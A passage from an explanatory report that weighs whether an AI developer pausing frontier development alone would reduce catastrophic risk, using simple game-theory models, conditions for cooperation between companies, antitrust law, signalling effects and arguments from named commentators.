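| 100% | build | −11 | −11 |

With no risk of catastrophe, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 50%, the best choice is to do what the rival does. If it is 100%, building is never the better choice.

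If p is the chance of a catastrophe, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which reaches zero at a risk of 45%. Above that, neither player wants to build if the other holds back. Grace invented the stakes, and human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the price of building an AI model. If each player lost 1,000 units in a catastrophe instead of ten, the game would stop being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of about 0.9%.

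So a company that takes the danger seriously may sincerely prefer a joint pause and still refuse to pause alone. In this game, if the rival is definitely building, holding back makes sense only when the risk of catastrophe is above 90%, however bad the catastrophe would be, because the rival already creates all of the risk and a second builder adds none. In reality, a second company racing to build the same thing probably adds some risk.

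Askell and colleagues give five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a pause in late 2026.

| Condition | What it means | How far it held in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to keep their word | Partly. Amodei has proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access, who could check |
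| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | Yes, if Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates and others don't | Only for short pauses |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by continuing while others stop | Poorly, because customers can switch easily and leads are short |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates | More clearly after the summer's security incidents |

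Askell and colleagues suggest that companies can improve these conditions by correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of their work to oversight and rewarding high safety standards. They also point out that being first may matter less than companies think. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if that advantage is large, companies have less reason to race.

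### The case against stopping alone

In its June 2026 essay calling for a coordinated pause, Anthropic objected to pausing alone not only because the front-runner would change, but also because a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Felstead agrees that a pause should be collective. He cites the 2023 open letter that asked every AI company to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

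The worry about the least cautious developers is the strongest part of this case, because a lead gives a company room to be careful. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that AI companies can reduce the risk by spending more on monitoring or by delaying when something looks dangerous, but that they need a lead and some market power to do either. He expects that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes an immediate stop look less urgent. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. Askell and colleagues cite economic research that supports part of his argument: in a race with no finishing line, a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is larger.

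The writer Scott Alexander made the best-known version of the argument in *Against SURA*, where SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he says he would most like everyone to pause, including governments, or failing that, the most safety-minded companies to pause together. Alexander also wants to keep open a fallback in which the careful companies build as large a lead as they can, use it to make their most powerful AI safe, and release that AI just before less careful rivals catch up. A company that stops today gives up the lead that this plan depends on.

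American competition law could also make a joint pause difficult. Felstead explains that courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. The Supreme Court has refused to accept public safety as a defence, in a case where an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding. Promises, notification duties, checks and penalties would make a joint pause more effective, but they would also make it easier to prove that the companies had an agreement.

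A company that pauses on its own raises little legal concern, but Felstead considers such a pause ineffective. He sees a joint pause as useful, though companies that coordinate one might break the law. He thinks the best solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when models reach specified danger levels. Until then, the safest legal way to reach a joint pause may be for one company to stop first and for others to follow, each making its own decision.

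Critics also doubt that "we are the careful ones" is a good reason to continue. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) asks what happens if everybody reasons like this. He thinks Alexander's fallback is much the same in practice as the cruder view that America must win the race, because under both, people who trust themselves should speed up. Felstead makes the related point that every leading company may conclude it should keep going because it believes it is more careful than its competitors, although they can't all be right.

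Losing the lead may also be less harmful than it seems. In one of Grace's more detailed models, a player faces a rival who puts everything into winning. The player can compete or work on safety, and half the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival. With the values she chose, the player should work only on safety, because a fairly safe victory by the rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own. This holds even though working only on safety reduces the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero. Grace doesn't think these models are very good, but they show that racing isn't automatically the best response to a reckless competitor.

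### What a costly pause might change

A company that stops training loses time and perhaps customers, while one that only signs a petition loses very little. Rivals and governments therefore have more reason to believe a company that says it is frightened if it has also stopped training. This is the main argument that one company stopping alone could have a large effect.

In reply to Anthropic's June essay, a forum contributor described how a pause might work. Anthropic would stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask the other companies to join. He thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under enormous pressure to do so, because the leaders of both had said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies might not follow, but he doubted they could catch up much in three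 months.

He didn't expect the pause to hurt Anthropic's business much either. The company had refused the Pentagon's demands over how the military could use Claude, and he thought the gain to its reputation had outweighed the harm. Others in the discussion were unconvinced. One replied that ending all work on better models was much riskier for revenue than a dispute with the Pentagon. The same person thought a lone pause could be tried only once and was very unlikely to lead to a global one.

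The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence that restraint can prompt governments to act. Axios reported that it pushed the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. In Germany, Claudia Plattner, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, called for a national AI safety institute. The forum contributor gave much of the credit to Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. But Anthropic had also revealed that Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and that alone might have alarmed governments. A company that paused training without publishing evidence of a danger might get much less attention.

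Signals also matter in international negotiations. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it safely could. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he sees a pause mainly as a way to get an agreement.

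Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a unilateral pause that the company could end. The company would stop capabilities research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a common definition. If it resumed before a rival overtook it, the pause wouldn't change who was in front, so Anthropic's main objection wouldn't apply. But with a lead of only weeks or months, it couldn't wait long for others to respond. Irving also admits that the evidence about whether a pause was working would be ambiguous, and that companies aren't used to acting on such evidence.

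OpenAI and Anthropic both paused that summer in reaction to security incidents of their own, so Anthropic may not have been following OpenAI's example, although it disclosed its pause only weeks after OpenAI did. According to Nolan, some people in the industry credited the employees' petition for the pauses. Nolan thought the two companies were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the agreement among major AI companies that September as a rare moment, but found that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

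No rival had publicly matched Anthropic's November delay by 5 December. On the day Amodei announced it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, Lotz reported. They did not announce a new delay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. Five days is a short time to judge the response, and a six-week delay to one run may be too small a sacrifice to test whether a larger one would persuade anyone.

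Amodei's own strategy relies on a different kind of influence, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in his November essay. A company adopts a responsible practice, and others copy it to compete. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. A leading company can influence others more strongly, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

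The practice of giving outside evaluators employee-like access may be spreading from one company to others. Anthropic committed to it on its own in September, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps across the industry. But a company can admit evaluators without giving up its lead, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a long pause.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example is less powerful from there. If a company can influence standards from second place, that influence isn't a good enough reason to insist on being first.

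Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could build it safely. Unlike the offer in the June essay, this promise doesn't depend on what rivals do.

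Häggström thinks that condition should already apply. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but after seeing the 14-day waiting period he thought 85 was closer. He also criticises Amodei for supporting waits of 60 to 90 days but adopting them only if competitors do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do. That is hard to dispute if stopping does delay the disaster, but Anthropic's June essay raises the possibility that stopping alone would bring it closer by putting somebody less careful in charge.

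### What each side would have to show

These disagreements come down largely to how likely rivals are to follow and how much more careful the leader is than the company that would replace it. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if A stays in front and 12% if B takes over, and that a joint pause would reduce it to 5%. Let q be the chance that A's stop leads to a joint pause. A's stop then reduces the risk by 5 percentage points with probability q and raises it by 2 points otherwise, so it helps if

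5q > 2(1 − q),

or if q is more than about 29%. If B is almost as careful as A, with a risk of 10.5%, then q needs to be only about 9%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the month or so gained by stopping alone and any safety work that A's staff do in the meantime.

A company that wants to continue should therefore give evidence that it is safer than its likely replacement, and by how much. The leading companies may find that difficult. Amodei wrote in September that incidents like the Hugging Face hack, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people need a very good reason to keep making something that might kill everyone.

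Supporters of one developer stopping alone should name the rivals they expect to follow and explain why those companies would do so before the leader's advantage ran out. Altman and Hassabis have both talked about stopping if others did, which gives the argument some support, but neither has committed his company to a definition of stopping or a way of checking it. Supporters also need a plan for using the time gained.

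People also disagree about how much to worry about stopping for too long. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the world is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting AI development, and that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much restraint. Amodei gives more weight to the harm a delay could do, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.
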